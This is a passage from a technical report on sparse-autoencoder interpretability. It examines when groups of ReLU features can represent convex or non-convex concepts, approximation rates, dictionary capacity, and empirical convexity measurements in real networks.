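The theorem on approximation gives no group sizes. For smooth shapes, Zhang and colleagues supply a rate. Suppose that the concept lies in a flat subspace with $r\ge 2$ dimensions, and that all the weight lies there too, with a continuous density that is positive everywhere in the subspace. Let $K$ be a closed, bounded convex region in the subspace with a smooth boundary that curves outwards everywhere. (Formally, the boundary is twice continuously differentiable and has positive Gaussian curvature.) Then for every large enough $m$, some group of at most $m$ features satisfies

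$$e(C,\theta)\le \nu(C\,\triangle\,K)+A_K\,m^{-2/(r-1)} .$$

The first term is the mismatch between the concept and the chosen convex region. It equals the irreducible error only if a best convex region exists and meets the smoothness conditions. The second term is the excess error from replacing a curved boundary with $m$ flat pieces. The constant $A_K$ depends on the region, the density and $r$, but not on $m$. In one dimension, two features are enough for any interval because there is no curve to approximate.

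The exponent comes from classical work on approximating curved bodies by polytopes, the higher-dimensional versions of polygons. *From Circles to Convex Bodies* (Hoehner, 2025) surveys that work, starting with the circle. When a regular polygon with $N$ sides is inscribed in a circle of radius 1, the gap between them is widest at the middle of each side, where it is about $\pi^2/(2N^2)$. Doubling the number of sides therefore reduces the gap to about a quarter. The missing area shrinks at about the same rate. A polygon with 10 sides misses 6.5% of the disk, and one with 20 sides misses 1.6%.

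In $r$ dimensions, the gap between a curved boundary and a flat face still grows with the square of the face's width, but narrowing the faces takes more of them as $r$ increases. The boundary of an $r$-dimensional region has $r-1$ dimensions, so halving the width of every face takes about $2^{r-1}$ times as many faces. With $m$ faces, the width of each scales roughly as $m^{-1/(r-1)}$, so the gap scales roughly as $m^{-2/(r-1)}$.

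Halving the excess error therefore takes $2^{(r-1)/2}$ times as many features:

| Dimensions $r$ | Excess error shrinks like | Features needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $m^{-1}$ | 2 times as many |
| 9 | $m^{-1/4}$ | 16 times as many |
| 17 | $m^{-1/8}$ | 256 times as many |

If a concept filled all 768 dimensions of a layer, the factor would be about $10^{115}$. So even a convex concept can be impractical to fit closely, especially since every feature in the group has to be active on the concept's examples. The factor depends on the dimension of the flat subspace that the concept and the weighting occupy, which may be much smaller than the layer's.

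For smooth, positively curved bodies, no placement of the boundaries improves the exponent. Hoehner reports a theorem by Monika Ludwig that the smallest possible volume error for such bodies, multiplied by $m^{2/(r-1)}$, tends to a positive constant. The curvature condition is necessary because a cube has flat sides and $2r$ features fit it exactly. The upper bound, however, does not seem to require smoothness. Hoehner also describes results from the 1970s by Dudley and by Bronshtein and Ivanov, which give every convex body, smooth or not, a polytope whose greatest distance from the body shrinks at the same rate. If the density is bounded, the weight of the mismatch then shrinks at least as fast. Kur, in *Approximation of the Euclidean ball by polytopes* (2017), notes that when the dimension is fixed and the number of faces grows, the ball is the hardest to approximate of all convex bodies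 with the same volume.

Zhang and colleagues tested the rate on synthetic concepts in 4, 8 and 16 dimensions, using half-spaces they placed themselves instead of trained features. They rescaled each concept to a ball, spread $m$ directions almost evenly around it and set all the boundaries at the same distance from the centre. They fitted this distance to the data. The error fell at the predicted rate or faster. The best groups of features from trained autoencoders followed a broadly similar curve.

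This is better evidence in four dimensions than in sixteen, because as $m$ grows from $r+1$ to 1,024, the range they tested, the formula predicts that the excess error shrinks by a factor of about 35 in four dimensions but only 1.7 in sixteen. They also chose the constant $A_K$ to put the predicted curve just above the measured one, so the comparison tests the slope, not the size of the error.

### The same shape under another weighting

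The rate describes what happens when the dimension stays fixed and the number of features grows. When the dimension grows instead, the number of features needed for a fixed accuracy depends heavily on how error is weighted. De, Nadimpalli and Servedio (2023), in *Gaussian Approximation of Convex Sets by Intersections of Halfspaces*, studied a ball in $n$ dimensions that contains half the weight of a standard Gaussian distribution. For a small fixed error under that weighting, the number of half-spaces must grow like 2 raised to a multiple of $\sqrt n$, and a number of this form is also enough. Earlier work had shown that if error is measured by volume, counted equally inside and outside the ball, the exponent must grow in proportion to $n$.

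For some convex sets, the number of half-spaces that guarantees a given error doesn't depend on the dimension $n$. *Optimal Sparsification of Gaussian Processes* (Nadimpalli, 2026) gives such a bound for sets whose flat boundaries, possibly infinitely many, all lie within a distance $s$ of the origin. Under Gaussian weighting, the number that guarantees an error of at most $\varepsilon$ is exponential in roughly $s^4/\varepsilon^2$. The constant is unspecified, so the result describes scaling but can't be used to choose a dictionary's width. It also doesn't help with the Gaussian ball, whose boundaries lie at a distance of about $\sqrt n$, because the bound then grows with $n$.

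Nadimpalli also proves a lower bound for the cube that contains half the Gaussian weight. An error of at most $\varepsilon$ requires at least

$$\frac{2\,(1/2-\varepsilon)^2}{\ln 2}\;n$$

half-spaces. In 768 dimensions, an error of 0.1 takes at least 355 of them, and 1,536 describe the cube exactly. Tolerating a sizeable error therefore reduces the group by a factor of about four at most.

None of these counts applies directly to a real network, because its activation vectors follow neither a uniform nor a Gaussian distribution. But the counts do show that the number of features needed for a round concept in $n$ dimensions depends on the weighting.

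### How many concepts a dictionary can encode

Group size also limits how many concepts one dictionary can represent. Suppose the dictionary has $d$ features, each concept has its own group of at most $k$ of them, and no two concepts use the same group. Zhang and colleagues bound the number of concepts by counting the available groups:

$$\text{number of concepts}\le\sum_{j=1}^{\min(k,d)}\binom{d}{j}.$$

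Under exact separation, the groups of different concepts always differ.

With 1,000 features and one feature per concept, the limit is 1,000 concepts. With up to three features per concept, the limit is 166,667,500, made up of 1,000 single features, 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 triples. The same bound implies that, when $k$ is much smaller than $d$, the dictionary needs at least about $(k!\times\text{number of concepts})^{1/k}$ features. A million concepts would require a million features at one feature per concept, but the counting bound allows as few as 182 features if each concept can use up to three.

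These numbers are upper limits, and most groups in a dictionary may be useless. For the ten-dimensional cube from the discussion of separation, which has two features for each coordinate, the formula allows 616,665 concepts for 20 features in groups of up to ten. But a group that contains both features for the same coordinate is never active, which eliminates 557,617 groups, about nine in ten. Of the remaining 59,048, 1,024 pick out single corners and the others pick out edges, faces and larger parts of the cube.

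Groups that are active somewhere also constrain one another. Adding a feature to a group cannot enlarge its region, so if one concept has the group {1} and another has the group {1, 2}, the second concept must lie inside the first. This works for "animal" and "dog" but not for "dog" and "cat", which have no examples in common. Such concepts need groups that are never active together on the data, a requirement the count does not include.

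The count also doesn't reflect where the boundaries are. Two groups can have different regions that contain the same inputs, or regions that cut across every named concept. The sparsity penalty also works against large groups. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish the number of combinations from the number of usable ones. A wider dictionary supplies more candidate boundaries, but whether they combine to describe a concept well depends on where training puts them and which features it makes active together.

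## What the limit results assume

The limit on convex regions depends on assumptions about what counts as a concept, how features are combined, and where mistakes count. The limit survives changes to only some of these assumptions.

### Concepts as sets of vectors

The theorems define a concept as a set of activation vectors, so whether an input belongs to a concept depends only on its vector. If two inputs have the same vector but only one belongs to the concept, no method of reading the features can distinguish them.

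The theorems also assume that membership in a concept is all or nothing, but many concepts come in degrees. For example, people judge a robin to be a more typical bird than a penguin. The theorems still apply to a graded concept if we choose a cutoff, because "at least 70% typical" defines an ordinary set. Groups of features can closely fit the set at every cutoff only if all of these sets are convex. They are convex if the degree of membership is shaped like a bell curve, but not if it has two separate peaks, because at some cutoff the set splits into two pieces.

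A feature may also carry information in how strongly it fires. Suppose that activations between 0 and 2 mark one concept and activations above 2 mark another. The first concept's region is a slab between two parallel flat boundaries. The slab is convex but is not a half-space, so one feature can represent a region that normally takes a group of two features. If a concept corresponds to weak or very strong activation but not to moderate activation, its region has two separate parts and is not convex.

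Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested whether the set of active features reflects degrees of category membership. They used words that people had rated for typicality in psychology studies, such as "hawk" and "penguin" for the category "bird". They put each word into a fixed sentence, ran it through a small language model, and measured how far the features active on the member word overlapped with those active on the category word. For most categories, the ranking by overlap was essentially uncorrelated with the human ranking. The overlap measure ignores activation strength, but similarity computed from the full activation vectors also failed to match the human ratings, so the result doesn't show that strength carries the missing information.

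### "And", "or" and weighted sums

A conjunction stays convex even if it also requires some features to be silent. But suppose a concept applies wherever at least one feature on a list is active. Every feature on the list must then be silent on all of $D$, the data outside the concept, and therefore on the closed hull of $D$ too. For each point of $C$ outside that hull, the one-feature theorem gives a feature that is active there and silent on $D$. Because $C$ is closed and bounded, finitely many of these features cover it. So a list joined by "or" separates $C$ from $D$ exactly when

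$$C\cap\overline{\mathrm{Conv}(D)}=\varnothing .$$

Apart from boundary points, the condition for disjunctions is the condition for conjunctions with $C$ and $D$ exchanged. Suppose a concept's examples lie on a circle of radius 1 and all the other data lie within 0.3 of its centre. No conjunction can separate the concept, but three features joined by "or" can. If their directions are 120 degrees apart and each boundary is 0.4 from the centre, all three features are inactive only inside a triangle whose corners are 0.8 from the centre. This triangle contains all the inner data and none of the circle. If the concept is the inner data instead, a conjunction can separate it but a disjunction can't.

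Some concepts defeat both readings. On a number line, let $C$ contain 0 and 2, and let $D$ contain 1 and 3. The hull of $C$ contains 1, and the hull of $D$ contains 2. A weighted sum of three ReLU features still separates them:

$$f(x)=1-2a_1+4a_2-4a_3 .$$

| $x$ | Set | $a_1=\max(x,0)$ | $a_2=\max(x-1,0)$ | $a_3=\max(x-2,0)$ | $f(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $C$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | $D$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
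| 2 | $C$ | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | $D$ | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

Each feature adds a bend to the graph of $f$ at its own boundary, so with enough features the graph can follow any continuous curve over a bounded interval as closely as required. The same is true in any number of dimensions. A weighted sum of ReLU features is a neural network with one hidden layer, and by the universal approximation theorem, such networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region if we can choose the directions, biases and weights freely.

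Each activation is a convex function of $x$. If all the weights are negative, the region where the weighted sum exceeds a threshold is therefore convex. If they are all positive, the region where the sum does not exceed the threshold is convex. If the signs are mixed, neither region has to be convex.

The limits also depend on the number of features. *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (2018) shows that a network with one hidden layer no wider than the input assigns each class a single connected region, if the activation function always increases and the hidden layer's weight matrix has full rank. A thresholded sum of ReLU features with linearly independent directions also picks out a single connected region, because the lists of activations that pass the threshold form a convex set and raising a negative pre-ReLU score to zero doesn't change any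 activation. So a sum of ten such features in a 768-dimensional layer can pick out a bent region but not two separate ones. A full dictionary usually has more features than the layer has dimensions, so this restriction doesn't apply to it.

### What the features still encode

The convexity limit therefore concerns how someone reads the features, not what information the features hold. If an autoencoder reconstructed every activation vector perfectly, we could recover each vector from its feature activations and tell whether it belonged to any given set. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that good reconstruction preserves the geometry of the vectors but leaves open whether the features organise that geometry in a way people can interpret. Zhang and colleagues add that an autoencoder may still hold information about a concept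 even when no feature is active on all of the concept's examples.

The drawback of a flexible reading is that it can succeed whatever the features are. If we allow "or" between whole groups, we can give each example of a concept its own group and separate members from non-members in any finite dataset where the two never share a vector. The result would list the examples without describing the concept.

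Accurately predicting a concept from a weighted sum of autoencoder features is also weak evidence that the autoencoder has learned the concept, because an untrained autoencoder can sometimes support accurate predictions too. In *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) used such sums to predict the concept activations of concept bottleneck models, which are networks trained to predict human-labelled concepts as an intermediate step. For one image network on a dataset of bird photographs, the sums explained 96% of the variance with a trained autoencoder and 85% with a randomly initialised one. Training helped more on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, where the figures were 71% and 32%.

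### Which reading do researchers use?

Most researchers read features one at a time. *Position* (2025), a paper on using autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. Bolik and colleagues observe that most work on sparse autoencoders concerns individual features. The stricter one-feature theorem is the relevant limit for this practice.

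In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) join features with "or" rather than "and" to match human-labelled attributes of images. Their algorithm picks the feature that best matches the attribute, removes the examples it covers, and repeats this on the rest until another feature would no longer raise F1. Suppose an attribute has ten examples and the first feature is active on six of them and on nothing else, for an F1 of 0.75. If a second feature adds three more examples and one false match, F1 rises to 0.9.

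These combinations consistently matched the attributes better than the best single feature. But larger dictionaries scored higher partly because they offered more features to choose from, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder. One of their examples needs "and" instead of "or". They suggest that "striped belly" may split into a feature for stripes and a feature for bellies. Joining these with "or" would also cover striped wings and plain bellies.

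The best evidence for conjunctions is that they improve the match between features and concepts in trained autoencoders. Zhang and colleagues tested ten classes of photographs and five levels of star rating for review sentences. For 13 of these 15 concepts, the best score with ReLU features came from a conjunction of several. In one autoencoder, a conjunction of five features raised F1 for the tench, a fish, from 0.446 to 0.768. The gain for one-star reviews was smaller, from 0.541 to 0.590 with three features.

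Conjunctions can also have meanings of their own. In autoencoders trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B, Zhang and colleagues looked for rules that described the tokens on which two features were both active, and found one with an F1 above 0.7 for 31% of these overlaps. In one case, a feature for ancient names and a feature for outdated words overlapped on "ancient" and "fossil". When the first feature was active and the second was inactive, they found such a rule only 1 to 4% of the time. So people can rarely name a conjunction with an inactive feature, even though it is just as convex.

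The case against conjunctions is that features may switch off when the context changes. Bolik and colleagues compared the features active on phrases such as "shovel" and "yellow shovel". In 200 sequences of real phrases with up to five adjectives, adding adjectives switched off some of the features that had been active on the noun alone, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel. On synthetic data, sufficiently wide autoencoders kept the noun's features active and added features for the adjectives.

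Conjunctions are still possible despite this, because a group needs only its own members to stay active, not every feature that fires on the noun. But larger groups are more likely to lose a member. If each feature had an independent 90% chance of staying active, all five features in a group would stay active only 59% of the time.

### What could exist and what training finds

The theorems allow any encoder and any finite number of features. The limit on non-convex concepts would remain even with infinitely many features. The condition for exact separation by a group would weaken slightly, to $\mathrm{Conv}(C)\cap D=\varnothing$ without the closure, because each point of $D$ could have its own excluding feature.

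The assumption that the encoder can be chosen freely matters much more. No ReLU dictionary can represent a concept that fails the condition for groups, but a trained dictionary may still lack a suitable group for a concept that meets it.

In Zhang and colleagues' synthetic tests, one concept lay at the edge of the data, where a single flat boundary could separate it from the rest. In some dictionaries, one feature did this perfectly. In another, the best single feature had an F1 of only 0.475, and three features together reached 0.996. Someone who looked only at that dictionary might conclude that the concept needed several boundaries, but the dictionary had not learned one in the right place. Even these scores are favourable, because they come from the best of ten training runs.

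Zhang and colleagues compared trained features with half-spaces they placed themselves, using a second synthetic dataset with overlapping concepts. As the groups of features or half-spaces grew, the error of both approached the irreducible error, but the trained features did worse. A poor match between a concept and a trained autoencoder's features is therefore not enough to show that the concept is non-convex.

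### Concepts that touch

Exact separation can fail even when the error is negligible. For example, no group exactly separates the interval $C=[0,1]$ within the data $X=[0,2]$, but a group active between −1 and 1 misses only the endpoint 1, so it has zero error under a uniform weighting.

A small change of convention reverses this result. If we count a score of exactly zero as active, a feature with score $1-x$ separates $C$ perfectly. We could also keep the usual convention and say that the concept applies where a feature with score $x-1$ is inactive. Both changes work only where the boundary between the concept and the rest of the data is flat. If the concept is a disk inside a larger disk of data, finitely many flat boundaries cannot match its edge exactly under either convention.

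Concepts that divide up a continuous quantity naturally touch in this way, since "hot" begins where "warm" ends. A finite dataset has gaps between its points, so this problem disappears, but a single point can still make exact separation impossible. If one mislabelled image in a dataset of 10,000 lies inside the hull of the dog images, no group can separate "dog" exactly, even if a group gets all the other images right and its error is only 0.01%. For real data, the size of the error is more informative than whether exact separation is possible.

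### Where mistakes count

The size of the error depends on the weighting. Suppose the data fill three intervals on a number line, from 0 to 1, from 2 to 3 and from 4 to 5, and the concept consists of the first two. If only the data count, a group active from 0 to 3 has zero error. If the weight is uniform from 0 to 5, the gap between 1 and 2 and the two parts of the concept each have a weight of 0.2. Every convex region then has an error of at least 0.2, because it must either include the gap or leave out one part. With half the weight on the data and half spread uniformly, the irreducible error is 0.1.

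Counting the gap as an error also assumes that inputs in the gap would not belong to the concept. We can't check this against the data, because nobody has labelled an input there. If people would apply the label to those inputs too, the concept is convex and the apparent error comes from an incomplete sample. A description of how features behave on ordinary inputs can avoid this question by counting errors only on inputs in the data.

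In tests on photographs and reviews, Zhang and colleagues added artificial points with lengths and angles similar to those of real activation vectors. They kept only points outside the convex hull of all the data, so none could fall into a gap inside a concept's own hull. The tests measured whether a group's region extended too far beyond the data, but could not detect non-convexity caused by empty gaps.

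### Encoder regions and decoder cones

All the regions so far come from the encoder, which decides when a feature is active. Rocchi and colleagues study a different convex shape, which comes from the decoder. Their concept cone is the set of all vectors that one can build by adding up decoder directions with nonnegative weights:

$$\mathrm{cone}(d_1,\dots,d_m)=\Big\{\sum_i \alpha_i d_i:\ \alpha_i\ge 0\Big\}.$$

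In the limit results, a concept direction is recoverable from a dictionary if it lies in the dictionary's cone. This definition depends on which directions the features can combine to form, not on which inputs activate them.

The three features in the report's opening example show the difference between the cone and the region of the conjunction. Features 1 and 2 have decoder directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their cone is the quadrant where both coordinates are at least zero. Both are active where both coordinates exceed 0.5. Feature 3 has decoder direction (−0.7, −0.7). Adding it expands the cone to the whole plane, but the region where all three features are active shrinks to a triangle. In general, adding a feature can only enlarge the cone and shrink the region of the conjunction.

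The mathematical link between regions and cones uses encoder directions. If all the biases are zero, the region where a group is active is the dual of the cone that the group's encoder directions generate, apart from the region's boundary. The dual contains every vector that has a nonnegative dot product with each of those directions. For example, encoder directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) generate a cone 45 degrees wide, whose dual is 135 degrees wide. Zhang and colleagues point out that encoder and decoder directions can differ, and that nonzero biases turn the region into a general shape with flat faces instead of a cone.

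Rocchi and colleagues found that an autoencoder can match a bottleneck model's concept directions closely while its activations predict the concepts poorly. They measured coverage, the share of the bottleneck model's concept directions, by squared length, that the autoencoder's cone can reproduce with a sparse combination. On ImageNet with a vision transformer, an image network, coverage was 0.91 for a randomly initialised autoencoder and 0.01 for a trained one. But the trained autoencoder's activations explained 76% of the variance in the bottleneck model's concepts, compared with 20% for the random one. Rocchi and colleagues also compare activations across the dataset, because two features with similar directions can fire on different inputs if their encoders or thresholds differ.

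## Whether concepts in real networks occupy convex regions

The convexity limit matters in practice only if real concepts are non-convex where data lie. Cognitive science gives some reason to expect convex concepts, and several measurements on networks fit that expectation. But there are also clear counterexamples, and tests in hundreds of dimensions are easy to misread.

### Natural concepts as convex regions

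Peter Gärdenfors models human concepts as regions of a "conceptual space", whose dimensions are qualities such as brightness or size and in which points farther apart are less similar. He proposed that natural concepts, as opposed to arbitrary labels, are convex, so if two shades both count as red, every shade between them does too. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch et al., 2023) quotes a description of natural concepts as ones that many languages have words for and that people learn without much instruction.

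They also collect arguments for the proposal. A convex concept is easy to learn from a few examples, because a learner who knows two members can assume that everything between them belongs too. Convex regions also result when people classify things by their similarity to typical examples. Suppose each concept $i$ has a prototype $p_i$, and every point belongs to the concept with the nearest prototype. A point $x$ is closer to $p_i$ than to $p_j$ when

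$$2\,(p_i-p_j)\cdot x>\lVert p_i\rVert^2-\lVert p_j\rVert^2 .$$

The squared length of $x$ appears in both squared distances and cancels, so the boundary between two concepts is flat. With $n$ prototypes, each concept is the intersection of $n-1$ half-spaces, so a group of $n-1$ ReLU features can match it exactly.

In *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, Hernández Conde argues that requiring concepts to be convex is problematic both in general and within Gärdenfors's own theory. The abstract of a talk, *Natural concepts in conceptual spaces*, gives the example of "child" in a space of ages and heights. A convex region for "child" may include combinations that never occur, such as a one-year-old who is 1.50 m tall, so some researchers prefer a non-convex region. This objection is weak if the region only has to fit the data, because a slanted band that rises with age is also convex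 and excludes the tall one-year-old.

Gärdenfors's proposal concerns a space built from human similarity judgements. Even if he is right about people, a concept that is convex in that space may not be convex in a layer of a neural network.

### Two measures of convexity

Tětková and colleagues developed two scores for how convex a class is at a given layer. For the Euclidean score, they take pairs of activation vectors that the network assigns to the same class, place ten equally spaced points on the segment between each pair, and feed the points through the remaining layers. The score is the average share of points that the network still assigns to the class.

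The graph score uses paths through the data instead of straight lines. A graph links each activation vector to its ten nearest neighbours, and the score uses the shortest path in this graph between two members of a class. The score is the average share of intermediate points on these paths that belong to the class. A pair with a direct link counts as 1, and a pair with no path between them counts as 0.

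The graph and Euclidean scores can differ. If a class forms a ring, the shortest paths run around the ring and the graph score is high, although a ring is not convex. A class made up of two distant clusters on the same side of a flat boundary can have a perfect Euclidean score and a low graph score. Across the classes tested, the correlation between the scores was 0.57. Only the Euclidean score is directly relevant to ReLU features, because the region where such a feature is active contains the straight segment between any two of its points.

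The tests covered five networks, each of which had learned from unlabelled data before any training on classes:

| Data | Network | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | data2vec | 1,000 |
| Spoken digits | wav2vec 2.0 | 10 |
| Newsgroup posts | RoBERTa | 20 |
| Wrist-worn motion sensors | a one-dimensional ResNet | 4 |
| Images of blood cells | I-JEPA | 8 |

With random class labels, the graph score is about 1 divided by the number of classes, and every measured score was well above this baseline. In the motion-sensor network, the Euclidean score rose from about 80% at the first measured layer to 100% at the last. In the text network, it rose sharply in the second half of the layers. Fine-tuning, which continues training with the class labels as targets, generally raised both scores. In *Peeking inside AI brains* (Jensen, 2025), Lars Kai Hansen, who led the work, calls convexity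 "surprisingly common in deep networks".

The 100% at the last layer is true by construction, so the result is informative only for earlier layers. The final classifier computes one linear score per class and picks the highest. The difference between two linear scores is itself linear, so the region where one class outscores all the others is an intersection of half-spaces, which is always convex.

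The regions are also defined by the network's predictions rather than by human labels. For networks without fine-tuning, Tětková and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the last layer and used its predictions as the class labels at every layer. On ImageNet, that classifier labelled only 46.8% of the validation images correctly. The measured region for "tench" is therefore the set of vectors that the later layers turn into the prediction "tench", which may differ a lot from the set of vectors that photographs of tench produce.

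A high Euclidean score is also compatible with a large hole. Suppose a class occupies a disk of radius 1 except for a round hole of radius $\rho$ at its centre, and its examples are spread evenly around the rim. Averaged over all pairs of examples, the share of the segment that lies inside the class is

$$\sqrt{1-\rho^2}.$$

With a hole of radius 0.5, the score is 0.87, because most segments miss the hole or cross only part of it. The same ring had an irreducible error of 0.25 under a uniform weighting. So a score of 80 or 90% is evidence that straight lines between examples mostly stay in the class, but it does not mean that a convex region fits the class well.

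Convexity may also help a network learn. Classes with higher convexity scores before fine-tuning tended to have higher recall afterwards, but the correlation was only 0.24 for the Euclidean score and 0.22 for the graph score. In the supplement to the journal version, *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2025), a linear fit between graph convexity and later accuracy explains 27% of the variance when all five domains are pooled but 7% among the 1,000 image classes alone, so much of the pooled relationship may come from differences between domains. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues found in *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) that convexity in vision transformers also correlates with agreement between the networks and human behavioural data.

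### Image patches as mixtures of archetypes

A different argument for convexity starts from how vision transformers compute. These networks divide an image into patches and represent each patch with an activation vector called a token. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 features on DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. The decoder directions were more similar to one another than they would be if the network kept its concepts as close to perpendicular as possible. The tokens of a single image also formed a smooth, low-dimensional cloud, even with position information removed.

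To explain this, they propose that each token is a sum of several mixtures. One mixture might be mostly "rabbit" among a set of animal archetypes, a second mostly "brown" among colours, and a third mostly "fluffy" among textures. The mechanism is attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different patches. An attention head outputs

$$\sum_j \alpha_j v_j,\qquad \alpha_j\ge 0,\qquad \sum_j\alpha_j=1,$$

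where $v_j$ is a vector computed from patch $j$. The weights are nonnegative and sum to one, so the output lies in the convex hull of the vectors $v_j$. The layer adds up the outputs of its heads. The set of all sums that take one point from each hull is called a Minkowski sum, and it is convex because the average of two such sums is another such sum.

If this account is right, concepts of a certain kind are convex. For example, the tokens in which the "rabbit" archetype can make up at least half of the animal mixture form a convex set. Each is a halfway point between "rabbit" and some other animal mixture, plus anything from the colour and texture hulls. But a convex set of possible tokens also has non-convex subsets. "Rabbit or snake" consists of two separate corners of the animal hull, and the account does not make their union convex.

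The vectors $v_j$ also change from image to image, so each image has its own hulls. A concept that appears in many images occupies a union of these hulls, which need not be convex. Fel and colleagues present the account as a working hypothesis with preliminary support.

### Separating photographs and reviews

Zhang and colleagues tested human labels directly, on the same photographs and Yelp review sentences that they used to score conjunctions. They represented each photograph as a 768-dimensional vector from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, and each sentence as a 1,536-dimensional vector.

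They looked for a flat boundary between two classes with a linear support vector machine (SVM), which finds the boundary with the widest margin while penalizing each point on the wrong side. They set the penalty constant to 10,000 for the first fit and multiplied it by 100 for each later fit, stopping when no errors remained, when the number of errors stopped changing, or after four fits. If no errors remained, the convex hulls of the two classes were disjoint. Otherwise, they classified the hulls as overlapping and recorded the share of each concept's points that the SVM misclassified.

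They ran this test for every pair of classes and for each class against all the others. The second version tests whether one feature could separate a class from the rest. Among the photographs, its error was lowest for the tench and highest for the chain saw. Among the reviews, it was lowest for one star and highest for four stars.

The order of the star ratings may partly explain the difference. If the ratings lie roughly in order along some direction, a single boundary can separate the one-star sentences at the end, but four-star sentences have neighbours on both sides and need two boundaries. The labels are another likely source of error, because each sentence is given the rating of its whole review. A sentence such as "We came for lunch" can therefore appear under any rating, and no boundary of any shape can separate identical sentences, because their vectors are identical.

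As in the XOR pattern, overlapping hulls rule out a single feature but not a group of features. A group is certain to fail only if a point outside the concept lies in the hull of the concept's examples, and the SVM does not test for this. The SVM's errors are also training errors, measured on the same points used to fit its boundary.

### Representations and labels that are not convex

The clearest known counterexample comes from *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Potts, Manning and Geiger, 2024). Csordás et al. trained recurrent networks to repeat a sequence after reading it one item at a time into a single activation vector. Small networks stored the items at different magnitudes instead of in different directions. Csordás et al. called these "onion" representations, because one has to peel off the largest item to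 reach the next.

A simplified version with two letters shows why this breaks convexity. The letter $a$ has the vector (1, 0) and $b$ has the vector (0, 1). The network stores a pair of letters as the first letter's vector plus 0.3 times the second's.

| Sequence | Activation vector | Is the second letter $a$? |
|---|---|---|
| $aa$ | (1.3, 0) | yes |
| $ab$ | (1, 0.3) | no |
| $ba$ | (0.3, 1) | yes |
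| $bb$ | (0, 1.3) | no |

The four vectors lie on a straight line in the order of the table, so the answers alternate along it. The vector for $ab$ is 0.7 times the vector for $aa$ plus 0.3 times the vector for $ba$. Any group of features active on both sequences ending in $a$ is therefore also active on $ab$. Joining features with "or" fails too, because the vector for $ba$ lies between those for $ab$ and $bb$. One feature is enough to identify the first letter.

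This behaviour appeared in small recurrent networks on an artificial copying task. Larger networks of the same kind kept the items in separate linear subspaces, which suggests that the onion arises because the small networks have too few dimensions. This result proves that training can produce non-convex concepts, but it is weak evidence about how often large transformers contain them.

Some human labels are disjunctive by definition, but they can still occupy a convex region in some layers. Suppose a museum gives a discount to visitors under 16 or over 65. In a layer that represents age along one direction, the discount group has two parts with everyone else between them, so its region is not convex. A later layer that computes who gets the discount may represent the result along a separate direction, which would make the region convex.

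Labels that depend on context can work in the same way. Fel and colleagues found features that were active everywhere in an image except on a particular object. These features stopped activating when the researchers removed the object, so they did not simply detect background. They seem to mark patches outside the object in images that contain it. Attention can copy information about the rest of the image into every token, which allows a single feature to pick out patches as different as grass, sky and a table.

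In Zhang and colleagues' two-dimensional synthetic data, the best single ReLU feature for a cluster surrounded by others had an F1 of 0.405, and a group of seven features reached 0.887. Concepts that surround others cannot be captured this way. Labels such as "abnormal" may be examples, since inputs can differ from normal ones in many directions and the normal ones may lie in the middle. Circular concepts such as the days of the week raise related problems.

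### Why small samples look convex

In high dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any small sample, whatever the labels mean. Thomas Cover counted the possibilities in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities with Applications in Pattern Recognition* (1965). Take $N$ points in $d$ dimensions in general position, which means that no more of them than necessary share a line, plane or hyperplane. There are $2^N$ ways to label each point as in or out. A boundary through the origin can produce

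$$2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

of them, which is exactly half when $N=2d$. ReLU features have a bias, so their boundaries need not pass through the origin. This has the same effect as one extra dimension, and the halfway point moves to $2d+2$.

In the plane, a linear boundary with a bias can produce 14 of the 16 labelings of four points. For the corners of a square, the two exceptions are the XOR pattern and its reverse. With six points, a linear boundary can produce 32 of the 64 labelings.

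In 768 dimensions, the change from almost always separable to almost never separable is abrupt:

| Points | Share of labelings that one feature can separate |
|---|---|
| up to 769 | all |
| 1,400 | more than 99.9% |
| 1,538 | 50% |
| 1,700 | less than 0.01% |

A boundary that perfectly separates 1,000 labeled vectors in such a layer is therefore no evidence about the concept. It would be evidence of structure with 13,000 vectors, because a random half-and-half labeling of that many would almost never allow a perfect boundary.

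The same count shows how a very non-convex concept can pass. Suppose a concept fills the surface of a sphere in 768 dimensions and a non-member sits at the centre. A feature can include every sampled example and exclude the centre only if some direction has a positive dot product with all the examples. If the examples are independent and spread evenly over the sphere, each is as likely to fall at any point as at its opposite, so the probability that such a direction exists equals Cover's share for boundaries through the origin. This probability is one half with 1,536 examples. With 1,000, one feature can almost certainly separate the examples from the centre, even though the full sphere surrounds the centre.

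Groups pass even more easily. A group fails only if a non-member lies in the hull of the concept's examples, and Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that new samples almost never fall inside the hull of a training set once the data have more than about 100 dimensions. For points from a Gaussian distribution, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only when the number of samples exceeds roughly

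$$\frac{2^{d/2}}{d}.$$

This is about 1,100 samples in 30 dimensions, $10^{13}$ in 100 dimensions and $5\times10^{112}$ in 768 dimensions. They found the same pattern in image data, including the learned representations of image networks.

Real activation vectors are not Gaussian, and most of their variation may lie in far fewer directions than the layer has dimensions. But if the vectors vary substantially in even 100 directions, some group of features can separate almost any labeling of any realistic sample. That group could need up to one feature for every excluded point, so the test is meaningful only if it requires the group to be small.

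### What held-out data add

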